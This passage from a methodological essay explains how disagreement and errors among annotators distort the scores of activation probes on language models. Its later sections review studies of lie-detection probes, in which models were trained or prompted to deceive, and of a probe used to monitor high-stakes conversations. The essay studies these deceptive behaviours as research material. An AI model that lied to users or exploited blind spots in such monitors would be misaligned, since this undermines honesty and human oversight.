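The estimate is also only as precise as kappa. If the confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.45 to 0.75, a score of 85% against single labels implies a true accuracy from 90% to slightly over 100%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a kappa as low as 0.45 doesn't fit the observed score under these assumptions.

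### Comparing two layers

Researchers often compare probes on different layers to find where a network represents a concept. If the true accuracies are A₁ and A₂, the observed gap is (A₁ − A₂)(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of the labels. With a kappa of 0.60, true accuracies of 90% and 80% become 81.0% and 73.2% when scored against one annotator's labels, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.7. Against the majority vote of three annotators, the gap would be 9.3 points.

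Label errors shrink the measured gap between two probes, so detecting it takes more test items. The random variation in the comparison stays almost unchanged, because when the probes give different answers, exactly one matches the label, whether or not the label is right. The number of items needed therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which equals 1/κ. At a kappa of 0.60, the researcher needs about two-thirds more items than with perfect labels.

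### AUROC and correlations

AUROC compares an item labelled harmful with one labelled safe. Let p₊ be the share of items labelled harmful that really are harmful, and p₋ the share of items labelled safe that are really harmful. A general result that Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (p₊ − p₋)(true AUROC − 0.5)

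In the balanced model, p₊ = 1 − e and p₋ = e, so the formula simplifies to e + (true AUROC)(1 − 2e). This has the same form as the formula for accuracy, and the ceiling at a kappa of 0.60 is again 0.887. The two ceilings differ when one label is rare. If annotators are 95% accurate but only one item in twenty is harmful, a perfect probe has an expected accuracy of 95% but an expected AUROC of only about 0.75, because half the items labelled harmful are safe.

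For ratings on a scale, such as harm from 1 to 5, the matching tool is the correction for attenuation that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of ratings × reliability of probe scores)

Reliability here means the correlation expected between two independent measurements of the same items. A probe gives the same score every time it is run on the same activations, so it usually makes sense to set its reliability to 1 and correct only for the ratings. If two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.60, the expected correlation between a perfect probe's scores and one annotator's ratings is √0.60, or about 0.77. This is the ceiling for the probe's score. An observed correlation of 0.55 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.71. Averaging three annotators' ratings raises the reliability to (3 × 0.60) / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about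 0.82, and the ceiling to about 0.90.

Spearman's correction is closely related to the error-rate model. For two balanced labels, kappa equals the correlation between the annotators' labels, so unreliable labels shrink a correlation to √κ, or 1 − 2e, times its true value. Both methods assume that errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values.

### Why agreement between people is not the ceiling

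Researchers have often treated the agreement between annotators as the highest score a classifier could reach. For example, *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) has as its main hypothesis that agreement approximates an upper bound on performance. The error-rate model shows why this is wrong. When two annotators disagree, either could be at fault, but a perfect probe loses points only for the label's errors. These are the expected rates when kappa is 0.60:

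| Comparison | Expected match |
|---|---|
| Two annotators | 80.0% |
| An annotator and the majority of three others | 86.0% |
| A perfect probe and one annotator | 88.7% |
| An annotator and a majority of three that includes them | 90.0% |
| A perfect probe and a majority of three | 96.5% |

A probe that scores 90% against majority labels therefore can't be called "superhuman" just because two people agree on only 80% of items. A fairer human baseline is 86%, the rate at which an annotator who had no vote in the majority agrees with it. The choice of baseline made a large difference in *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, a study of assigning diagnosis codes to medical records. On the test set, one annotator's F1 was 75.8 and 67.3 against the other two annotators, but 84.6 against a majority that included that annotator's own vote. The best system scored 79.2 against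 the same annotator, so it agreed with that person more than either colleague did.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number for each item. A classifier learned from 1,000 of these labels, half from each annotator. On new items, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the classifier's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35. The annotators' random choices largely cancelled out in training, so the classifier learned mainly the pattern they shared.

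The classifier had access to all the information the annotators used, which a real probe may not. In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues hid one of two variables from the classifier, and its performance could fall below the annotators' agreement if that variable mattered enough. They also found that agreement and performance were positively correlated (r = 0.48), because noisy labels lower both. So low agreement is a reason to expect a low score, even though it doesn't set the limit on that score.

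### The high-stakes probes

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples, and also labelled six outside datasets used as tests. It rated each text from 1 to 10 and gave a confidence score. The researchers discarded texts rated 4 to 7 and those with low confidence scores. The paper gives the confidence cut-off as 8 in one place and 6 in another. The researchers then balanced each test set between high and low stakes.

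The main probe's mean AUROC on the six test sets was about 0.92. It was 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with harmful requests, and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, which contains prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour.

The study's main contributors checked the labels by rating a small sample from each test set and converting their ratings to high or low using a threshold of 5. Because the test sets are balanced, the error-rate model predicts that these reviewers would match GPT-4o's labels at a rate of 1 − e if those labels were always right. Here, e is calculated from the reviewers' agreement with each other. The last column of the table gives this prediction, and the margins are the published 95% intervals, in percentage points.

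| Test set | Reviewers with each other | Reviewers with GPT-4o | Predicted match if GPT-4o made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 80.0% ± 13.0 | 88.6% ± 9.8 | 88.7% |
| MT Samples | 85.0% ± 11.6 | 93.2% ± 7.8 | 91.8% |
| MTS Dialog | 78.4% ± 13.9 | 83.8% ± 8.6 | 87.7% |
| ToolACE | 79.5% ± 13.3 | 87.2% ± 7.6 | 88.4% |
| Aya Redteaming | 58.3% ± 21.3 | 75.0% ± 12.7 | 70.4% |
| Mental Health | 84.6% ± 11.9 | 92.3% ± 6.0 | 91.6% |
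| Mean of the six | 77.6% | 86.7% | 86.4% |

The averages are almost exactly what we would expect if errors were independent. On Aya Redteaming, reviewers matched GPT-4o more often than independent errors would allow, even if GPT-4o's labels were perfect. This is weak evidence against independence because the sample was only about two dozen prompts and the interval for agreement between reviewers runs from 37% to 80%. At the top of that interval, the predicted match would be about 89%.

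The paper gives margins of 14.1 and 8.7 points for the two overall means, but these margins are averages of the six individual margins. If the six samples are independent, the means are accurate to within about 6 and 4 points.

McKenzie and colleagues take the reviewers' agreement with GPT-4o as a sign that its labels are consistent and match human judgement. The figures support the claim about consistency, but they don't show that the labels are right, because reviewers who shared a mistaken idea of "high stakes" with GPT-4o would produce the same numbers. The reviewers also helped design the study, so they may have agreed with GPT-4o more than outsiders would. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the concept.

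The probe's reported AUROC of 0.90 measures how well it matches GPT-4o's judgements, and its score against a person's judgements could be much lower. On Aya Redteaming, reviewers disagreed with GPT-4o's labels 25% of the time. If those disagreements were unrelated to the probe's scores, its AUROC against one reviewer's labels would be about 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.70. The same calculation for Anthropic HH-RLHF gives about 0.85. The true values may be higher, because reviewers probably disagree with GPT-4o most often on borderline texts, where a changed label lowers the AUROC less.

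Disagreement doesn't explain all the variation between the test sets. The probes did poorly compared with other classifiers on Mental Health, where the reviewers often agreed. On Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every alternative except Llama-3.3-70B itself. McKenzie and colleagues tentatively attribute this result to language models interpreting such fuzzy cases differently.

### What discarding unclear items hides

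The reviewers rated texts that had already passed GPT-4o's filter, but they still disagreed about more than a fifth of them. Discarding the texts that GPT-4o classed as unclear therefore did not leave only texts that people found clear. Some of these disagreements may be small, since ratings of 4 and 6 fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The reviewers' ratings differed by 1.7 points on average, and by 2.1 on Aya Redteaming.

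The filter also limits what the probe's score covers. Suppose 700 of 1,000 messages are clear and 300 are middling, and a probe matches the labels on 92% of the clear ones and 60% of the middling ones. The same probe's accuracy is 92% if the researcher drops the middling messages and 82.4% if they keep them. Someone using the probe as a monitor would have to deal with all 1,000 messages.

False alarms are harder to judge for the same reason. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts when the researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of low-stakes ones. But the low-stakes texts were only those GPT-4o rated 1 to 3, so these results don't show whether the probe also flags many texts rated 4 or 5.

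How much dropping disputed items changes a score depends heavily on what share of the test set they make up. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) report that their classifier, which chose between options such as which department should handle a support ticket, missed the reference label on 39.9% of the items where a second model disagreed with that label, and on 12.2% of the others. Dropping the disputed items would raise its accuracy only from about 86.9% to 87.8%, because they made up just 3.5% of the test set.

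Removing unclear items from the training data is easier to defend than removing them from the test data, since such items are poor examples of either class. If a researcher removes them from the test data, the claim covers only clear cases, and readers need to know what share of the items was removed and by what rule.

### Where the assumptions fail

Some items are harder than others, and this can lower the ceiling without changing kappa. Suppose annotators always label 60% of items correctly and pick a label at random for the other 40%. Kappa is again 0.60, but a perfect probe now scores 80% against single labels instead of 88.7%. Using the majority of three labels doesn't raise its score, because a majority of random choices is still random.

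Three annotators per item can't reveal the difference, since both situations produce unanimous votes on 70% of items. Five annotators can:

| Vote | Every item equally hard | 40% of items labelled at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 55% | 62.5% |
| 4–1 | 35% | 12.5% |
| 3–2 | 10% | 25% |

These two cases are the extremes. If annotators are interchangeable and label each item independently, the ceiling on expected accuracy against a single annotator's label is at least their raw agreement R and at most (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2. If R is 80%, the ceiling is between 80% and 88.7%. A researcher who knows only the agreement rate should report this range.

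#### Items without a true label

If people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive, a probe has no "true accuracy" on that joke, but it can still predict what annotators will say. If 60% of them would call the joke offensive, the best prediction is "offensive", which matches a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time. Averaging these best possible rates over all items gives a ceiling on the probe's expected agreement with annotators, and calculating it doesn't require true labels.

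*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows that this ceiling is hard to estimate with few annotators. If 80% of people would choose a label, three annotators will agree unanimously about half the time, and the item will then look undisputed. Treating the three annotators' vote shares as the population's gives an average minimum error of 16% for items with this 80% split, when the real figure is 20%.

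GoEmotions has about 3.4 annotators per comment. With its emotions grouped into seven classes, Inoshita's estimates of the minimum possible error ranged from 25.8% using the raw votes to 39.1% after a correction for small samples. A publicly available classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, so depending on the estimate, it either had much room to improve or had none. Across all the methods, including some that tried to remove careless labels, the unavoidable share of this classifier's error ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. After allowing for further uncertainty, Inoshita concluded only that at least about 33% of its error was unavoidable. That figure is specific to these annotators, instructions and categories.

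#### Errors a probe can learn

The formula fails most seriously when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose they all label harmless questions about "killing" a computer process as harmful, these questions make up 10% of the items, and all the other labels are correct. Kappa is 1, so the formula gives a ceiling of 100%. A probe that is right about every item scores only 90%, while one that responds to the word "kill" as the annotators do can score 100%.

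A probe can pass the calculated ceiling by learning to copy the particular annotators who labelled its data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that classifiers of brain recordings exceeded the limit expected from agreement between experts, which earlier work had put at 82% to 88%. It attributes this to the dataset having been labelled by one team, whose judgement a model can learn to copy. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly warns that a classifier that beats a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset.

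*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. In the error-rate model, this bound holds for any probe that beats chance, because independent errors can only reduce its score. It does not hold for the probe that responds to "kill", which scores 100% but has a true accuracy of 90%.

Checking the labels independently can estimate the ceiling more directly than measuring agreement. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) tests detectors that judge whether a Tamil speaker who pauses on the phone has finished talking. A model labelled the clips, and one person checked 197 of them by ear. The labels were right on 99.3% of clips where two other sources of evidence agreed and 93.5% where they conflicted. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the test set gives a ceiling of 97.1%. The best detector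 scored 86.1%, so label errors were probably not its main problem. Santhoshkumar warns that a score well above 97.1% would mean the detector was matching the labelling model's errors. The ceiling is approximate because the listener made at least three mistakes.

### When label errors change which model looks best

Independent errors shrink the gap between two probes but don't change their expected order. Errors that a probe can learn may reverse it. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong in a predictable way:

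| | Matches correct labels | Matches wrong labels | Observed accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 10 | 88% | 20% | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| Probe on layer 20 | 87% | 70% | 85.3% | 81.3% |

A researcher would conclude that layer 20 represents the concept better, when its probe is only better at reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such reversals in ordinary classifiers. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets, then had crowd workers check flagged items, with five workers per item. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in a set were wrong. The estimate for IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled for sentiment, was 2.9%.

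On the two image datasets that Northcutt and colleagues studied in detail, correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models, and the corrected labels less often. The researchers calculated that on ImageNet, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by 6%. These results are evidence that label errors could reverse rankings in noisier data.

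More recently, Khan and Misri measured how predictable errors in training labels affect accuracy, keeping the test labels unchanged. Replacing 10% of the training labels at random made no detectable difference to accuracy, and replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points. When they instead replaced 20% with the option that was most confusing to earlier models, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and language models wrote all the original labels, so the effects might differ for human annotators. The larger drop from predictable errors fits the theory, since random errors partly cancel out in training, while the classifier learns a different rule from consistent ones.

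A researcher can check two probes for a reversal by having new annotators relabel only the items on which the probes give different answers, since the other items don't affect the gap between their accuracies. The annotators work without seeing the old labels or the probes' answers. If the gap disappears or changes sign, the original labels caused the apparent difference between the layers.

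## Testing a probe on the items annotators dispute

Suppose two definitions of harmfulness both count bomb-making instructions as harmful and recipes as safe, but only one counts a novelist's question about poison as harmful. On items where the definitions agree, any probe gets the same score against both, so those items can't show which definition the probe follows, however many there are.

Suppose the definitions agree on 850 of the 1,000 prompts in a test set and give opposite labels to the other 150. A probe matches the agreed label on 95% of the 850 prompts and definition A's label on 90% of the 150.

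| Scored against | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.95 × 850 + 0.90 × 150) / 1,000 | 94.3% |
| B | (0.95 × 850 + 0.10 × 150) / 1,000 | 82.3% |
| Either, with disputed prompts dropped | 0.95 | 95.0% |

Dropping the disputed prompts gives the best score, but it also removes the only evidence about which definition the probe follows. A probe that followed definition B on 90% of the disputed prompts would also score 95% once those prompts were dropped.

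An overall score can hide the difference even if it includes every prompt. If d is the share of disputed items and q is the share of those on which the probe follows A, the two scores differ by d(2q − 1). The difference is 12 points here, but it would be only 1.6 points if 2% of the items were disputed. Researchers should therefore report the score on disputed items separately.

### How to run the test

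1. Write down the rival definitions before looking at the probe's answers. They might include the annotators' majority view, a written policy, one group's view, and a surface cue such as the presence of a violent word.
2. Find or write items to which the definitions give different labels.
3. Fix the probe, including its layer, weights and threshold.
4. Score it against each definition on those items.

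To distinguish three definitions, researchers need items for each pair on which the two definitions give different labels. Suppose a policy forbids any discussion of how poisons work but allows jokes about religion, while most annotators would allow the discussion and forbid the jokes.

| Prompt | Majority view | Written policy | Contains "kill" or "poison" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | Safe | Safe | Harmful |
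| How would the poison in my novel work? | Safe | Harmful | Harmful |
| Write a joke mocking a religion | Harmful | Safe | Safe |

The poison question alone can't distinguish a probe that follows the policy from one that detects the word "poison". The Python question can.

The disputed items should also include some that only A calls harmful and some that only B does. If only A called them harmful, as with the novelist's question, a probe that classified every unfamiliar prompt as harmful would appear to match A's labels perfectly.

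The result means different things depending on the training data. If the researcher trained the probe on disputed items with A's labels and it matches A's labels on new ones, A's distinction can be recovered from the activations, though B's might be too. If the researcher trained it only on agreed items, the labels fit both definitions, and the test shows how the fitted direction extends to disputed items.

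One annotator's labels can serve as a definition if that person labels consistently. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for lasting habits among the four VariErr annotators, whose pairwise kappas ranged from 0.31 to 0.41. Given one label and its explanation, a classifier identified the annotator about 57% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 label-explanation pairs, it was right 96% of the time. The classifier probably relied partly on writing style, so the annotator should still relabel a sample to check their consistency.

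### How many disputed items are enough

A probe that follows neither definition will match A on about half the disputed items. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate q from 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs roughly

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − 0.5)²

For q = 60%, this gives 194 items, or about 200. For q = 70%, it gives only about 47, and for q = 55%, nearly 800. If 15% of prompts are disputed, a random sample would need about 1,300 prompts to include 200 disputed ones.

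Label errors increase the number of items the test needs. If annotators applying definition A mislabel 10% of the disputed items at random, a true rate of 60% will look like 58%, and the test will need about 300 items. Such errors are likely because disputed items are often hard to label under any definition.

### Three definitions of a semantic role

Linguists have several ways to label who did what to whom in a sentence. PropBank uses numbered roles whose meaning can depend on the verb. VerbNet uses about 30 general roles, such as Agent and Instrument. FrameNet defines roles for each kind of situation, such as Buyer and Seller for a purchase. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) tested whether the choice of labeling scheme affects probing results.

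They probed a multilingual version of BERT using English and German sentences already labeled under all three schemes. Within each language, the text was the same across schemes and only the role labels differed. Each probe combined all the layers, learning one set of layer weights for the verb and another for the participant whose role it had to predict.

| Scheme | English roles | English accuracy | German roles | German accuracy |
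|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

The English scores are close, but the probes relied on different layers. For the participant, all three probes relied mostly on the layers useful for grammatical relations. For the verb, the English PropBank probe used those layers too, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes put more weight on lower layers, which carry information about word identity. The earlier finding that BERT processes semantic roles after syntax came from PropBank-style labels, so it may partly reflect that labeling scheme.

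The number of roles is unlikely to explain the whole difference. German PropBank has only ten roles, but its probe used the layers for the verb much as the VerbNet and FrameNet probes did. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to the German labels, which other researchers had converted from FrameNet-style annotations. Two datasets can therefore give different probing results even when their annotation schemes have the same name.

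Each scheme had its own probe, so this isn't quite the rival-definitions test. The study shows that the labels affect where researchers find semantic roles in BERT, but it doesn't show which scheme, if any, BERT follows.

### Told to deceive or actually lying

A probe meant to detect lies may instead have learned what the model was supposed to say. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to separate these possibilities. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

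On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials gets the same labels under either definition. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so a probe that ranks trials well by one ranks them badly by the other, and its two AUROCs add up to 1.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and so 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. Someone who treated the first probe as a truth probe might therefore have wrongly concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

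That second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have decoded a copy the model had retained. The result still shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it.

Ally-trained probes don't always follow the required answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In all these cases, the training labels were consistent with both the truth and the required answer, and only the rival trials showed which one each probe followed.

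The game also shows why researchers should fix the probe before comparing conditions. Jayabahu gave 14 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals to Llama-3.1-8B. Probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs for the truth from 0.080 to 1.000, but one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. With one wording, the retrained and fixed probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. Most of the apparent variation came from retraining. A fixed probe can also fail. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, one fixed probe fell to 0.282 while retrained probes reached 1.000.

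#### Probes trained on instructions

Many deception probes learn from pairs of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) places the same factual statement after an honest or a dishonest system prompt and trains the probe to predict which prompt preceded it. It leaves out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't use whether the statement is true. The label therefore records what the model was told to do and carries no information about whether the statement is false.

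When a model writes its own answers, "was told to deceive" and "actually lied" can partly overlap. If a test uses both instructions equally often, in situations where the deceptive one calls for a lie, the labels agree at a rate of

½[(1 − h) + d]

where h is how often the model lies when told to be honest, and d is how often it lies when told to deceive. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of such trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5%. A Qwen model obeyed both instructions every time. The labels agreed completely, and its trials could not show which one a probe had learned.

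The test therefore needs more trials when the model is more obedient. Jayabahu suggests at least 25 trials on which the labels differ, which takes about 100 trials in total if the labels agree 75% of the time, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. Getting the 200 disputed items calculated above would take eight times as many.

Jayabahu also trained probes to detect the deceptive instruction, then looked only at trials where the model had received it. In some of these trials, the model answered truthfully anyway. If the probes detected lying, they should have scored the lies higher than the truthful answers. Only two of the five instruction wordings produced enough of both to compare. The final-layer AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so the probes did not consistently track lying.

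*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a way to collect lies and honest answers to the same prompt. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and keep the question only if the answer never changes. They then add a hint that favours a different answer and sample up to 16 replies. If some replies keep the original answer and others switch, the question provides an honest and a deceptive example with identical instructions. This left 197 to 601 questions per model. The method's weakness is its assumption that the hint didn't change what the model believed. If it did, the switched answers would be mistakes rather than lies.

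Models that lie inconsistently are useful for this kind of test. *Did you lie?* (2026), which evaluates detectors on 13 models trained to deceive, excluded one variant because it didn't lie consistently enough to provide training data. That variant's honest answers could have helped to show whether a detector identifies lies in particular answers or only models that were trained to deceive.

### When the model plays a character

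Role-play adds another rival definition of a lie, as a statement that doesn't match the character's beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 personas that reject basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses, half from the personas and half from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said. Using the persona's beliefs as the standard would reverse the labels.

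At first, each response followed the prompt that had produced it, so all the false answers came after a persona prompt and all the true ones after an assistant prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the persona prompt. In a separate compliance test, they made the correct answer break a formatting rule. For example, the response to a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets is either (13) or [11].

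The table gives AUROCs for identifying the truthful answer in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions before the same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
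| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Five quite different probes score almost equally well in the first column, but their scores diverge in the second. The "Did you lie?" probe's 0.328 for the assistant's view is equivalent to 0.672 for the persona's, but this doesn't show that it detects what the persona believes. The false answers were also the ones the model was more likely to write and the ones that complied with the prompt, so belief, likelihood and compliance all predict the same ranking.

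von Klinski and colleagues built the compliance test and two others to separate these explanations. On Llama, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 when only likelihood or the persona's belief pointed away from the truth, which leaves compliance as the best explanation of the three. On Gemma 4 31B, however, it was nearly perfect on all three tests and still scored only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Some other difference must have misled it.

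The new probe's training data included questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, so its perfect score on the compliance test is weaker evidence than its 0.976 on the personas, which it never trained on. Even so, following the assistant's view in role-play counts as success only if the goal is to flag false statements regardless of why the model makes them. For someone interested in intent, many of the flagged statements may not be lies.

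### Whether the network represents the ambiguity

The tests so far check which annotators' label a probe matches on a disputed item. A network might instead represent that the item has more than one reasonable reading. Models' written output gives some evidence for this. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about a legal question when its three human annotators agreed less. But a model could produce that pattern without any internal signal for ambiguity, for example if unusual wording makes both people and models less certain.

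In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired ambiguous questions with clearer versions, such as "Who was the president in 1989?" and "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" In each of three models, they averaged a middle layer's activations over all the tokens in each question. Probes trained on 400 questions of each kind classified new ones with 90.7% to 97.1% accuracy.

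The signal was concentrated in a few entries of the activation list. The researchers ranked the entries by their weight in the probe, then added random noise to the top ones until accuracy collapsed. Adding noise to one entry, which they call a neuron, was enough in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B required three. They found the same neurons with two separate datasets. Changing only these neurons also made the models decline to answer or ask for clarification on 12% to 52% of ambiguous questions they had previously answered.

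The main weakness is that the clear questions were usually the ambiguous ones with words added, so a probe could detect length or extra detail instead of ambiguity. The classifiers based on these neurons also labelled 89% to 99% of 1,000 trivia questions as clear, but trivia questions tend to be long and detailed, so this result doesn't show which of these the classifiers detect.

Question length is a particular concern when activations are averaged over tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries take very large, nearly constant values at a few tokens, such as the first token and some punctuation. In Mistral-7B, this happens at entry 2070, which is also the "ambiguity neuron" that Zhang and colleagues found in a later version of the model. Suppose the entry is 300 at the first token and close to zero elsewhere. Its average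 is about 37.5 for an eight-token question and 30 for a ten-token one, whatever the questions mean. Differences in length could therefore explain why the entry appears to track ambiguity, but neither study tested this, and it may not account for the results in the other models.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a related effect in probes for truth. In its paired statements, averaging over tokens gave the same result as using the last token and dividing by the statement's length. Without that division, the share of claims that one probe classified as true fell from 66% to 55%. A better test of the ambiguity neurons would compare clear and ambiguous questions of equal length and repeat the analysis without averaging.

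Even a real ambiguity signal might not track disagreement between annotators. The questions in this study lack a time, a place or some other detail, but people can disagree about a joke whose meaning is clear. To connect the two, researchers would need to check whether the neurons also respond to items on which many annotators split.

### Probes for the distribution of labels

A probe can learn the share of annotators who chose a label instead of the majority's choice. If 60 of 100 people call a prompt harmful, its target is p = 0.6. For a predicted probability r, the usual training loss becomes

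−[p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r)]

which is lowest when r = p. A majority label would set the target to 1 and treat this prompt like one that everybody called harmful.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this kind of training where annotators systematically disagree, and *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares ways of doing it. Both train whole models, which can teach a network about disagreement, so success doesn't show that the information was there beforehand. A probe on a frozen network would be a better test, but no published example appears to use the full distribution of human labels.

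Kuznetsov and Gurevych came closest to such a test in another experiment, where they trained probes to predict graded ratings of proto-roles, such as how likely it is that someone acted on purpose. On a five-point scale, the typical error ranged from about 0.7 points for being sentient to 1.1 for existing as a physical object (mean squared errors of 0.47 and 1.29). But the ratings came from only one annotator, so a middling rating could not reflect disagreement between annotators.

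ChaosNLI would suit this test because it has 100 labels per item, so the standard error of a vote share is at most 5 percentage points, compared with up to 29 for three annotators. The researcher should compare the new probe with one trained on majority labels, since that probe may also give middling scores to disputed items. The results would suggest that the activations carry extra information about disagreement only if the new probe predicted the vote shares of new items better. Even then, the researcher would need to check whether the items' length or wording explained the improvement.

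### What an intermediate score can mean

A probe might give "How do I shoot my friend at the wedding?" a score of 0.5 for harmfulness. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, and very different activations can produce the same sum, so the score alone doesn't show that the network represents the question as ambiguous.

| Possible explanation | A way to check |
|---|---|
| The network represents both readings | Train separate probes for violence and photography. Both should score high |
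| The network has picked up neither reading | Both of those probes should score low |
| The item is mildly harmful | Ask annotators for graded ratings. They should cluster in the middle |
| The probe has seen too few similar items | Retrain it on different samples. Its score should vary widely |

The researcher can also add words that make the meaning clear. If "with my new camera" lowers the probe's score and "with my new rifle" raises it, the probe responds to the difference between the readings. The network may still have represented only one reading, or neither, before the extra words appeared.

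## What interventions and circuits show about a disputed concept

A probe shows what someone can read from a network's activations. Researchers often want to make a stronger claim, such as that a direction or a circuit "computes sentiment". To support it, they change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Four claims in one

"This mechanism computes X" combines four claims, which need different evidence.

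| Claim | Evidence for it | Where human labels come in |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the activations carry information about X | A probe predicts X on new items | Training and scoring the probe |
| Dependence: the output depends on that information | Changing it alters the output more than an equally large random change does | Hardly at all, if the output is a choice between fixed words |
| Specificity: the dependence follows X and not a near relative of X | The output responds when X changes alone, but not when the relative does | Finding and labelling items on which X and its relative differ |
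| Generality: all this holds beyond the tested inputs | The same results on new kinds of input | Labelling the new inputs, including disputed ones |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make similar distinctions using refusal as an example. If activations at one layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that the change has this effect under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the model's refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

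Specificity depends most on annotators. Approval usually occurs together with similar concepts, such as enthusiasm and a cheerful mood, and annotators often disagree about the items that distinguish them.

### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a single direction that represents sentiment in small open models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They started with templated reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", which the model had to sum up in a word. The labels came from their own word lists. Most of the words are clearly positive or negative, like "wonderful" and "dreadful", but the positive list included "adequate", and the test words included "modern" as positive and "ancient" as negative.

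The researchers found the direction using five methods. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the five results had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other and at most 0.02 with a random direction. Two of the methods, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), did not use the labels. K-means sorts activations into two clusters, and PCA finds the line along which they vary most. Their agreement with the other methods suggests that the direction is a prominent pattern in these activations. But the researchers had chosen words that were nearly all plainly positive or negative, so that contrast was likely to stand out.

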